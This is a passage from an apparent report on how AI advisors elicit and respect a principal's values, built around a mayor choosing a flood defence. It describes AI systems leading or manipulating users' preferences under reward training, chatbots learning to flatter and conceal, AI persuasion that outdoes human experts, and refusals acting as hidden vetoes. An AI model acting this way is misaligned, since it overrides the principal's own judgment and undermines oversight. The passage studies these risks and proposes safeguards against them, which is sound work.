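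Just having to give a reason made these people notice considerations they had overlooked, even though nobody had argued with them. Their later answers may well be better than their earlier ones.

Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information might change them. This suggests a more mundane cause of instability, which is that when a question leaves out a fact, such as the age of a patient's children, people may fill the gap differently each time. The mayor might picture ankle-deep water one day and ruined ground floors the next, and so value a flooded home differently.

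Some apparent shifts in preference came from following a consistent rule. One participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar, because he used it to settle close cases. Software that assigned waiting time a single weight would have recorded this as a change in his preferences. Many participants said that weighing the factors was closest to what they did, but when interviewers asked about the weights, they could say only which factors mattered more.

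### What people say matters and what they reward

An advisor could avoid some of these problems by watching what the mayor chooses instead of asking what she values, but choices and stated values often differ. Gregory and colleagues cite findings that people who judge something as a whole use fewer of its features than they say they do. There is a hint of this in the kidney data, where the most stable participants relied on few factors but reported using more.

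*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. The paper uses PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual or safe, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, so the researchers could compare scores for answers to the same request.

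They then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to answers that had more of it, measuring each quality in three ways. The numbers below are the extra points, on a 100-point scale, for a typical step up in both the quality and its importance to the person.

| How the researchers measured the quality | Extra points |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, such as the share of numbers and names for "factual" | 0.00 |
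| Twelve text features, combined to match what readers perceived | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinion of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

People's stated priorities look meaningless on the first measure but predict something on the last, even after the researchers allowed for some models being better at everything. The last measure has weaknesses too. It describes a model's general reputation rather than the answer the reader sees, and the models' reputations on the seven qualities were highly correlated. The effect is also small. By comparison, a typical increase in answer length went with 5.56 more points, though the survey had never asked about length.

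People who had asked in their own words for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Knowing their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no further information about that weight. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an advisor learns more about a concrete feature such as length from a specific request than from a general priority.

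In the flood plan, the engineers measure relocation by the number of households moved. Suppose the mayor gives relocation a weight of 0.2 and then rejects the wall, which moves only 100 households, because those households are all on the same three streets and have known each other for decades. She may be following her weights closely if by "relocation" she means the break-up of a neighbourhood. The advisor should check whether the household count captures what she means before concluding that she doesn't follow her own weights.

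An advisor could also easily mistake a lack of evidence for unstable preferences. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. But simulations with stable differences between people gave equally low correlations, because participants had a median of only six conversations. An advisor that inferred the mayor's weights from six of her decisions would get widely varying estimates even if her weights stayed the same.

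### Noise and moral change

Keswani and colleagues divide the changes into those an AI system should follow, such as a judgment that has matured through reflection, and those it should ignore, such as the effects of tiredness. The same data can fit either kind of change. The participants who came to rely on one main factor may have been saving effort by the end of a long series of questions, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have found out what they cared about, which would favor their later answers. Some training methods give recent choices more weight and others treat odd choices as errors, but each method is right only if its designers have correctly guessed why the choices changed.

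The interviews suggest further causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause of the shift | How it might look in the mayor's case | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Her answers go back and forth, and she gives no new reason | Ask again on another day and use her usual answer |
| A close call | She wavers only near $237,000 a home | Tell her that the two plans nearly tie by her own values |
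| Missing facts | She imagines a different flood each time | State the depth and damage, then ask again |
| A rule that weights can't express | Relocation matters more to her when one street bears all of it | Change the criterion or the scoring |
| A change of mind | She gives a reason, and her later answers fit it | Use the new answer and keep the old one in the log |

If the mayor is indifferent between the wall and the pumps, the advisor's choice may not matter to her, but it matters a great deal to the 1,800 households that only the wall would keep dry and to the 100 that the wall would force to move. Boerstler and colleagues make this point about kidney patients. The advisor should therefore tell the mayor that the options are tied instead of picking one itself.

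To tell these causes apart, the advisor has to ask her why she changed her answer. Her explanation may not be accurate, but her choices alone rarely contain enough information to identify the cause. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit of learning from choices.

### Asking again, and in another way

The most direct remedy is to repeat the question. If the mayor gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and the advisor takes the majority of three answers, it will get her usual answer about 95 per cent of the time (0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14). This assumes that her answers are independent. The kidney studies hid the repeated pairs among dozens of others, but a mayor who hears the same question three times will remember what she said.

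The advisor can leave a few days between questions, swap the order of the plans and repeat only the questions whose answers could change the advice. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough when people's preferences are clear, but that nobody should use answers collected only once to set policy on a gravely important matter.

Asking the same question repeatedly reveals only random variation in the answers. If a mayor names a low price whenever she is asked for one, the advisor will mistake her consistency for conviction. Asking in two formats catches this, so the advisor should have her choose between whole plans as well as name a price. To ask about her promise to the harbour district, it could use a story instead of a number. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that ethical values are a poor match for the direct, unemotional questions of standard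 surveys and suggests more indirect and narrative ones.

If the mayor's answers differ between formats, the advisor knows that her view isn't settled, but not which answer to use. Gregory and colleagues favour building a value up from its parts, because people who judge a complex thing as a whole tend to overlook some of its features. Many economists prefer the judgment of the whole. The midpoint of the two answers would be a number the mayor never gave.

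The advisor can instead show the mayor the conflict: "You chose the wall, but the price you named favours the pumps." Keswani and colleagues suggest this for people who change their weights from session to session, though they did not test it. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some indirect support, as they found that predictions improved after people corrected a written description of their preferences. But the mayor may resolve the conflict in whichever way takes least effort, for instance by changing the price because it is only a number. The advisor should therefore present both answers as equally open to correction and ask her to give a reason for the one she changes.

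Finally, the advisor and the mayor can agree in advance on dates for reviewing her weights. The dates should fall while she can still change the plan, such as before the city borrows the money and before the builders start. Without set dates, she will probably review her weights only when she dislikes the advice.

### Whether a constructed preference is enough to act on

The advisor's claim to respect the mayor's values depends on her being the one who supplies them. If she would have given different weights to an equally good question, whoever chose the question partly determined her answer. Slovic asks how preferences can be defined, and in what sense they exist, if different procedures for eliciting them rank the options differently.

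Gregory and colleagues answer that a value can be defensible even though the interview helped to create it. Because there is no true figure to check a value against, they judge the process that produced it. A good method finds out the several things people value in the object before asking for trade-offs among them. It also avoids questions that people refuse to answer. In one survey they cite, 35 per cent of respondents rated cleaner air highly on other scales but refused to say what they would pay for it or did not answer.

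Their standard was meant for putting a price on environmental damage, often for a court, so it only partly applies here. For example, they would exclude anger at whoever caused the damage, because the law treats blame as irrelevant to the size of the loss, but a mayor is entitled to care about blame. The general idea still applies. Jurors have no opinion before a trial, yet people accept their verdict because the jurors heard the evidence and had to agree on a conclusion. In the same way, the mayor's weights can be her own even if she first thought of them on Tuesday, provided that she saw what they led to and had a real chance to change them.

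A mayor may give conflicting answers when the same question is put in two formats, whereas a jury's verdict does not depend on whether the clerk asks for a number or a name. This is a strong objection to relying on any single answer. It is much weaker once the mayor has answered in both formats, seen the conflict and given a reason for settling it one way. Her authority for the decision then comes from that reason, which she can defend to voters, and not from the accuracy of her first figure.

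How much the advisor may do with such a preference depends on whether she will review the result. The advisor needs relatively little evidence that the preference is stable to make a recommendation, because she can still reject it. It would need much more to sign contracts for her. It could reasonably act on an answer that held up across days and formats, such as a price for a flooded home that stayed well above or well below $237,000. If her price had been $150,000 one day and $370,000 the next, it should let her decide whether to sign.

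## How the questions can lead the principal

Even if the mayor's own views were steady, an interview could push her answers in one direction. To change the advice from the wall to the pumps, it would have to lower her price for sparing a home from about $370,000 to below $237,000, a cut of 36 per cent. It could do this through several smaller pushes whose effects multiply. Six that each took off 7.5 per cent would bring her price to about $232,000 (0.925⁶ ≈ 0.63), and she might not notice any of them.

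### Where an interview can push

The advisor's choice of criteria can change its advice without changing the price she puts on a flooded home. Suppose it asks whether she cares about years of building work, on which the wall and Retreat are equally bad and the pumps are best. She gives this criterion 40 points, as many as relocation. Pumps now beats the wall by 0.583 to 0.563, although she still values a flooded home at $370,000. If the advisor had asked about insurance premiums instead, and the wall did best on those, the wall's lead would have grown. A mayor could reasonably care about either, so a reader of the transcript would have no reason to object to either question.

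Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the question in terms of particular values. The framed chatbots significantly changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral one. But when the frame clashed with participants' own values, some held on to their original preference more firmly. An advisor that stresses the tax bill could therefore push some mayors towards choosing the wall, though the experiment covered only one policy question.

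The order of the questions affects what the mayor is thinking about when she names a figure. Baron and Leshner's participants accepted harmful policies more readily after rating specific risks. An advisor that discusses the tax bill before asking for the figure may have a similar effect.

Any number in a question can act as an anchor, as the starting points of SMART and swing weighting seem to have done. In the wheel-of-fortune demonstration, the average guess changed by about 36 per cent as much as the number on the wheel. If an anchor affected the mayor as strongly, a question that mentioned $100,000 a home would lower her figure from $370,000 to about $272,000. She would still choose the wall, so an anchor of this strength would need another influence to change her choice. The effect could be stronger or weaker for a value than for a fact about the United Nations.

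Example plans raise the same problem, because the advisor picks them. COPREF, the model of how shoppers form preferences, implies that people need examples of things they recognise only on sight. But the advisor can illustrate a flooded home with either a damp basement or a family on a roof. It can also include a plan nobody would choose, such as the $900m tidal barrier, which makes a $500m wall look moderately priced.

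After asking its questions, the advisor usually gives the principal a summary to approve. "You want to protect homes within a responsible budget" and "You want to protect homes even at considerable expense" both fit weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mayor would probably accept either. Similarly, one participant in a study by Yun and colleagues came to accept a model's low score for a value he had rated highly.

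The advisor also decides when to stop asking. Suppose that on a hard question the mayor gives her usual answer, which favours the wall, 86 per cent of the time, the average in the kidney study. If her answers are independent, an advisor that repeats the question until she favours the pumps will get that answer within five attempts 53 per cent of the time (1 − 0.86⁵). An advisor with no bad intentions follows the same procedure if it expects cost-conscious answers and double-checks only the surprising ones.

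### A conversation that names no values

Even an interviewer that avoids all of this may shift what people care about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they registered their plan in advance, with 200 American adults in four groups of 50. It had three phases:

1. Everyone read a real person's dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered a third of a 57-item questionnaire on values, without any AI.
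2. Everyone did the same with a second dilemma, but three of the groups first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The fourth group, the control, read a fixed AI-written text restating the considerations in the dilemma and could not reply to it.
3. Everyone did the same with a third dilemma, again without AI.

Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. All three models received the same instructions, which named no values and told them to act as a "thinking partner" that must never recommend anything, argue for a value or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked what main things were worth weighing.

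The main outcome was a *personal focus* score. Rahman and colleagues took a person's average rating of items about independence, pleasure, achievement and power, and subtracted her average rating of items about security, tradition and care for others. They first removed each person's overall average, since somebody who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as somebody who rates everything 3. The effect of a conversation was then:

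shift = (chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)

Before the conversations, all four groups leaned towards the social side. Afterwards, the three chat groups leaned towards the personal side. On a six-point scale, the shift was 0.43 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Rahman and colleagues note that experiments which deliberately prime or challenge particular values have effects of roughly this size. Nearly all of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People's ratings of caring about others, before the correction for their overall average, hardly changed.

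By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The chat groups' scores had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27. The control group's score had risen by 0.11, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing, so the chat groups had not simply returned to where they started. The third phase took people about six minutes, so the experiment did not measure whether any effect remained a day later.

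Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not predict how far their values had moved. They also adopted the models' language. Their written advice was closer in wording and meaning to their own conversation than to another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. A mayor may likewise approve the advisor's summary partly because she has started to use the advisor's phrases.

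This study differs from an interview about weights in several ways. Participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so the shift may not have changed any of the advice. The chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second phase, so either the model's replies or the extra thinking could have caused the shift. And a questionnaire on achievement and security does not show whether a mayor with more personal focus would spend more or less to keep a home dry.

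Designers should worry about when the advisor records the weights. Rahman and colleagues point to research showing that the values active at the moment of judgment best predict the choice. An advisor that records the mayor's weights at the end of the conversation does so when the conversation's influence is probably strongest.

### Persuasion on purpose

If a model can change people's views without being told to, one told to persuade should change them more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal in writing with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI models raised agreement by about 13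 points. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3.

The debaters included four world champions and had each spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect to 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's effect matched that of the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 50 words a message and slowed its replies to about a minute and a half, the debaters' averages. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

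In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on opinions persisted slightly more, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months.

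None of this shows that an advisor leads people by asking about their values. The models were instructed to change people's minds, and the researchers measured agreement with one proposal, which cannot be converted into a price for a flooded home. The nearest evidence on questions comes from the human persuaders, who said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the effect of questions from that of stories.

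The experiments suggest that an advisor's influence would come mostly from the factual claims in its explanations. The mayor needs some criteria explained before she can judge them. An advisor that explained the wall's dangers in twenty sentences and the pumps' dangers in three would be using what seems to be the most effective technique in these experiments, even if every sentence were true. Limiting the length of its messages would help, but short messages still moved people by nearly ten points.

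### Why a system might learn to lead

An advisor could learn to lead the mayor without being told to if its training rewarded the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most training methods score an AI system with one fixed *reward function*, a rule that turns each outcome into a number for how good it is. But people's preferences change, partly because of what the system does, so in their model the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

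In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three. Its best policy over three or more steps is therefore to convert him, even though the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

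An advisor can learn to lead the mayor in two steps if the push lowers her first rating by less than it raises her second. Suppose it learns from two ratings between 0 and 1. The mayor first rates the interview, then the advice. Her rating of the advice equals the recommended plan's score under the weights she holds by then. The advisor can hold a neutral interview or one that keeps returning to the tax bill. The tax-focused interview irritates her slightly and moves her weights for flooding, cost and relocation from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

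| Interview | Rating of interview | Advice | Rating of advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.600 | Wall | 0.675 | 1.275 |
| Leading | 0.590 | Pumps | 0.700 | 1.290 |

An advisor trained on the total of the ratings learns to lead the mayor with its questions. The pumps score only 0.500 by her original weights, so before the interview she would have called this a bad outcome. After it, she is happier with the pumps than she would have been with the wall. An advisor that counted only the first rating would choose the neutral interview.

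A push just large enough to change the advice would have lowered the advisor's reward. With a flooding weight of 0.4, the pumps score 0.600, less than the wall's original 0.675. The best plan's score is lowest, at 0.588, where the wall and the pumps tie, because a mayor who is torn between them isn't very pleased with either. An advisor rewarded for satisfaction therefore has a reason to push mayors away from close calls and towards strong opinions in either direction. If it raised this mayor's flooding weight to 0.6, the wall would score 0.775 and the advice would stay the same, so nobody would notice the push.

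Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who have two possible sets of values and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can achieve higher long-run average satisfaction after the change than it could before, then maximizing the sum of momentary satisfaction over a long enough period always favours causing the change. Shortening the period is not a reliable fix, because it can favour tactics such as clickbait, which gains attention at once but loses trust later.

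They then compare eight rules for deciding whose satisfaction should count. Applied to the mayor, the rules and their weaknesses are:

| Whose values the advisor serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Rewards the leading interview |
| Hers at the end | Rewards any conversion, since the earlier mayor has no say |
| Hers at the start | Holds her to her first answers even if she has learnt better |
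| Those she would have had at each moment without the advisor | Gives up on helping her improve them, and may still allow harmful influence |
| Hers at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the advisor | May leave the advisor with nothing useful it can do |
| Hers now, ignoring all later effects | Still allows influence that pays off immediately, and makes the advisor less capable |
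| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still push her away from it |
| Every version of her, none of whom may be worse off than without the advisor | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

An advisor that serves the principal's starting values can lead her into a life she comes to hate, even though this looks like the safest rule for an advisor that asks first. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will be averse to it once he becomes one. A system that served his ambition would keep urging him to pursue it.

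These small invented cases prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems fail in these ways. If an advisor does its arithmetic in ordinary software that was not trained on the mayor's ratings, that part of it has no such incentive. The language model that words the questions may have one, though. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues liken to serving the values a person ends up with. They suggest that this training may lead chatbots to flatter people and conceal things.

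### Teaching and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues count any change in a person's values as influence if it would not have happened without the system. By that standard the advisor can't avoid influencing the mayor, because without the interview she would have had no dollar figure for a flooded home, and now she has $370,000. Refusing to help her form a view would leave her with whatever the last lobbyist told her, which is no closer to her own values.

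*Teaching* changes the principal's answer by giving her a reason that is true, relevant and open to checking. *Manipulation* deliberately changes it without giving her such a reason. If an engineer explains that a wall can breach without warning, and the price she puts on the wall's protection falls, she has learnt something. If it falls because the interview opened with the figure $100,000, she has been given no reason to lower it. When nobody intended the push, "leading" is a fairer word than "manipulation", though the city buys the same pumps in either case.

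An auditor cannot tell which of the two has happened by asking the mayor afterwards whether she is content, since Bob is content with his conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story in his example, and none of the numbers, can make the influence look desirable. A pupil who dreads mathematics and comes to love it could have the same sequence of ratings as Bob. The two cases differ in how the change came about, so an auditor needs the transcript as well as the mayor's ratings.

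The advisor's selection of facts is harder to judge. Twenty sentences about breached walls can each be true and informative, but together they can mislead the mayor if the advisor leaves out how pumps fail. A fairer test is whether she would keep her new figure after hearing the best case against it. She can't hear every argument, and somebody has to decide which is the best one, so some of the advisor's influence will always depend on a choice she did not make.

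### Safeguards for the interview

The evidence for most safeguards shows only that they can be built. Changing when people are asked about their priorities has the best support. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring priorities before the conversation, using a separate method, or asking again later. They tested none of these as a remedy, but the shift they found had faded by the next task, so asking again the next morning would probably avoid an effect of that kind. Waiting a day would not avoid every effect, though. In an experiment they cite, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks.

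The mayor could write down a price before the first question and another the next day. If she wrote $370,000 and then $220,000, the advisor couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether she had learnt something or been led by the questions. It could ask her what changed her mind and look for that reason in the transcript.

*Randomised order* is easy for software. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that talk to people by voice, notes that they can shuffle both the questions and the answer choices. In a survey of thousands, the effects of order then roughly cancel out. The mayor, however, hears the questions in only one order. If she would say $370,000 after talking about floods and $200,000 after talking about taxes, shuffling leaves the choice between the wall and the pumps to chance. Shuffling stops a developer from picking the order that suits him. To protect the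 mayor from the effects of order as well, the advisor would have to ask in both orders, on different days, and show her any difference.

*Separating the interviewer from the advisor* means that one system collects the weights without access to the plans, and another does the calculation. The interviewer then can't steer the principal toward a particular plan, and if its training ignores how she rates the advice, the two-step incentive disappears too. But people's priorities moved in Rahman and colleagues' experiment even though the models had no recommendation to promote. Separation also makes the interview longer, because the interviewer can't go straight to asking whether a home is worth more than $237,000. It still needs the range of each criterion.

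*Opposed interviewers* would argue different sides, one for dry homes and the other for the budget. A designer could give both the same number of words, which fits the finding that the volume of claims persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, because each person in their experiments talked to one persuader at a time. Wise and colleagues' result gives some reason for doubt, since a mayor who hears a case against her values may dig in. Both advocates may also ignore the marshes. A simpler use of two interviewers is to have them work separately, one starting from floods and one from taxes, and compare the prices they get.

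*A published question script* lets residents and rival politicians see what the advisor asks. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) describes a chatbot that conducted 30-minute written interviews using a guide based on a polling expert's design. It was told to ask open, non-leading questions, acknowledge opinions without judging them, and avoid suggesting answers. But the chatbot wrote its own follow-up questions, which a script can't list in advance. The instructions also resemble those that failed to prevent the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

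Models can probably keep to a fixed list of questions. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, none of three studies of AI voice interviewers reported the interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order, even though one survey had 123 questions. But the script itself can be slanted, so publication helps only if someone with a different view of the flood plan reads the script and the transcript before the city decides.

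A person could check the follow-up questions. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), GPT-4o proposed one to three follow-up questions after each of the interviewee's answers, and a researcher decided whether and when to ask one. The procedure is workable, but the researchers did not test whether it prevents leading questions. A person approving questions one at a time would have no reason to reject "Do you care about years of building work?", because the fault, if there is one, is that the advisor never asked about insurance. The checker therefore needs to see the whole list of criteria, including those the advisor considered and dropped, and how the mayor's figure changed after each exchange.

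## The developer's values inside the advisor

Even a fair interview can't cover everything the calculation needs. Suppose the mayor runs out of time before the advisor asks how much sparing a home from flooding is worth to her, and the advisor uses a default of $200,000. That is below the break-even rate, so the advisor recommends the pumps, which would leave 1,800 more homes flooded than the wall would. If it had used the mayor's own value of about $370,000 per home, it would have recommended the wall. If nobody tells her about the default, she will think the recommendation follows from her own priorities.

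This can happen without anyone intending it. A programmer may have typed in the figure as a placeholder, or a language model may have produced it from patterns in its training data.

### Where built-in values enter

A default price is fairly easy to find because it is a number. Other built-in values can change the advice even when the advisor has the mayor's weights exactly right:

| Where the value enters | Example | Effect on the advice |
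|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes | The advisor ignores shallow floods, which are all that half of the 1,800 homes would suffer | The wall gets credit for 900 homes, worth $333m, and the pumps win |
| Searching for options | The advisor looks only for plans under $450m | The wall never appears, and Retreat beats the pumps by 0.594 to 0.500 |
| Filling in unasked trade-offs | The advisor prices a flooded home at $200,000 | The pumps win |
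| Refusing | The advisor won't assess plans that force people to move | Only the pumps are left |
| Wording the result | The summary opens with "five times the cost of the pumps" | The wall still scores highest, but the mayor may reject it |

The refusal has the same effect as a veto that the mayor never declared. The search is probably the hardest of these to notice, because nothing in the table shows that the advisor missed a plan.

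### The prices models put on discomfort

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured models' default trade-off rates. They told six language models to act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. They offered the user money to accept a longer wait for an appointment, a walk to a new location, a late food delivery or a painful electric shock. The models could answer only yes or no, so they could not ask what the user's time was worth. The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000, and the researchers made each one five times. They defined a model's price as the offer it accepts half the time.

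| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food an hour late | Shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

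The highest price the models put on an hour's wait is 55 times the lowest. If the user were offered €5 to wait an hour, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek would usually accept on the user's behalf, Mixtral and Claude would usually refuse, and GPT-4o would accept about half the time.

Small changes in wording also affected the prices. When the researchers rewrote the request in the first person, as a user might type it, GPT-4o's price for the wait fell by 53 per cent and Claude's by 39 per cent, while DeepSeek's more than doubled. In the flood plan, a 36 per cent fall in the price of a flooded home is enough to change the advice. When the prompt was in Chinese, Llama and Mixtral refused offers of up to €1,000. In one case, an extra or missing space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no.

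Telling the models to reason before answering removed much of their oddest behaviour, such as turning down money that came with no wait. It also changed the prices. Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. No single value for an hour's wait is right for everyone, so the figures can't show which model is best. But they suggest that if the mayor doesn't state a trade-off, the rate the advisor uses will depend on which model the developer chose and how someone worded the prompt.

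### Which values win when a model chooses

Most conflicts between values don't come with a price, so other researchers count how often a model chooses each value. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted to Reddit forums about careers, friendships and relationships. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in each dilemma, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers grouped the 2,288 values under four headings and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in every dilemma.

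All three models favoured connection with other people least and chose personal growth more often than security. The pattern was much the same across the four forums, and 92.5 per cent of the choices did not change when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

The study did not include people's own choices, so it can't show that people would have decided differently. The labels also allow only one value per option, and real options usually serve several. If the pattern did carry over to public decisions, a mayor who named a criterion such as "keeps neighbours together" without weighting it might get a low weight for it from all three models, and asking a second model wouldn't reveal the problem.

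*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgments with people's. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments by other users. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models, which were the closest match among single models, and by 22 points for a panel that mixed all the models. The match was good when people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap for GPT models grew to about 34 points, because even the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

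The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their value mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a crowd of commenters will raise more values than any one advisor, and Reddit users don't represent the public. The comparison is still useful because one model may advise hundreds of cities that would otherwise have hired different consultants. Russo and colleagues prompted the models with sets of values that people tend to raise on each topic, which improved the models' alignment with people by 64.3 per cent. That would help an advisor reflect the public's range of views, but the mayor needs it to use her own values.

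### Asking a model what it values

A developer who wanted to disclose a model's priorities might ask the model to list them. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested how well this works. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold, covering every pair of 16 values. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, and ranked the values by how often the models favored them.

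The models' stated priorities did not predict their choices. The correlation between the stated ranking and the ranking from choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first when they had to choose. The rankings from choices were also more consistent across settings than the stated rankings were across phrasings.

A language model wrote the dilemmas, which concerned AI systems with an incentive to behave riskily, such as by hiding another system's deception, so the rankings may not apply to city planning. They still show how much models can differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th.

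In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific cases. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. A model could answer that accurately and still choose differently when told to play a man named Peter. In another example, a car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting one person in one case and two in the other, and someone with a consistent view might swerve only in the first.

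These results and the weak match between models' stated reasons and their choices suggest that a developer should infer a model's defaults from its choices in cases close to the mayor's, and should not rely on the model's description of itself as disclosure.

### Reading and steering priorities inside a model

Researchers can also look for a model's priorities in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Che and Wu (2026) did this in *Constitutional Value Potentials* with five fairly small models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. A separate language model judged which value each response preserved, and the researchers looked for a pattern in the activations that predicted these judgments.

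In the simplest version, each value gets one number, called its loading (λ), and the activations for a given request and response reduce to one number, z:

margin of value A over value B = (λ_A − λ_B) × z

A positive margin predicts that the response will favour A. If the method has learnt the loadings of honesty and privacy from their conflicts with helpfulness, it can predict what happens when honesty conflicts with privacy, even without examples of that conflict. For pairs left out of training, it ranked a response that broke the stated priority above one that respected it 69 to 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

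Che and Wu also altered one model's activations to favour one value or the other. On a scale from −100 (only one value preserved) to 100 (only the other), pushing the activations in opposite directions produced responses 42.8 points apart on average, compared with 3.2 for random changes. The method worked less well for conflicts between protective values. With few examples to learn from, it got the order of honesty and privacy wrong. Strong pushes also made the responses less coherent.

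A developer could use such a tool to warn that a response is about to put cost before safety. The tool can't yet set a rate for trading one against the other, because 42.8 points on a judge's scale can't be converted into dollars per home.

### When the model supplies the weights

Researchers increasingly use a model to supply the weights on purpose. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), a model carries out every step of AHP, a method that compares criteria in pairs. It proposes the criteria, fills in the comparisons, calculates the weights and picks the option with the highest score.

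Han and colleagues tested this on legal questions with known answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3 per cent without AHP to 78.3 per cent with AHP instructions, and to 81.7 per cent when several copies of the model shared the work. Mistral and Llama 3 did worse with the instructions. The researchers also had pairs of law students apply AHP by hand, and discarded 12 of the 20 sets of judgments as invalid or inconsistent, which helps explain why people want to give the job to a model. It doesn't matter whose weights lead to a right answer, but the flood plan has no right answer to check the weights against.

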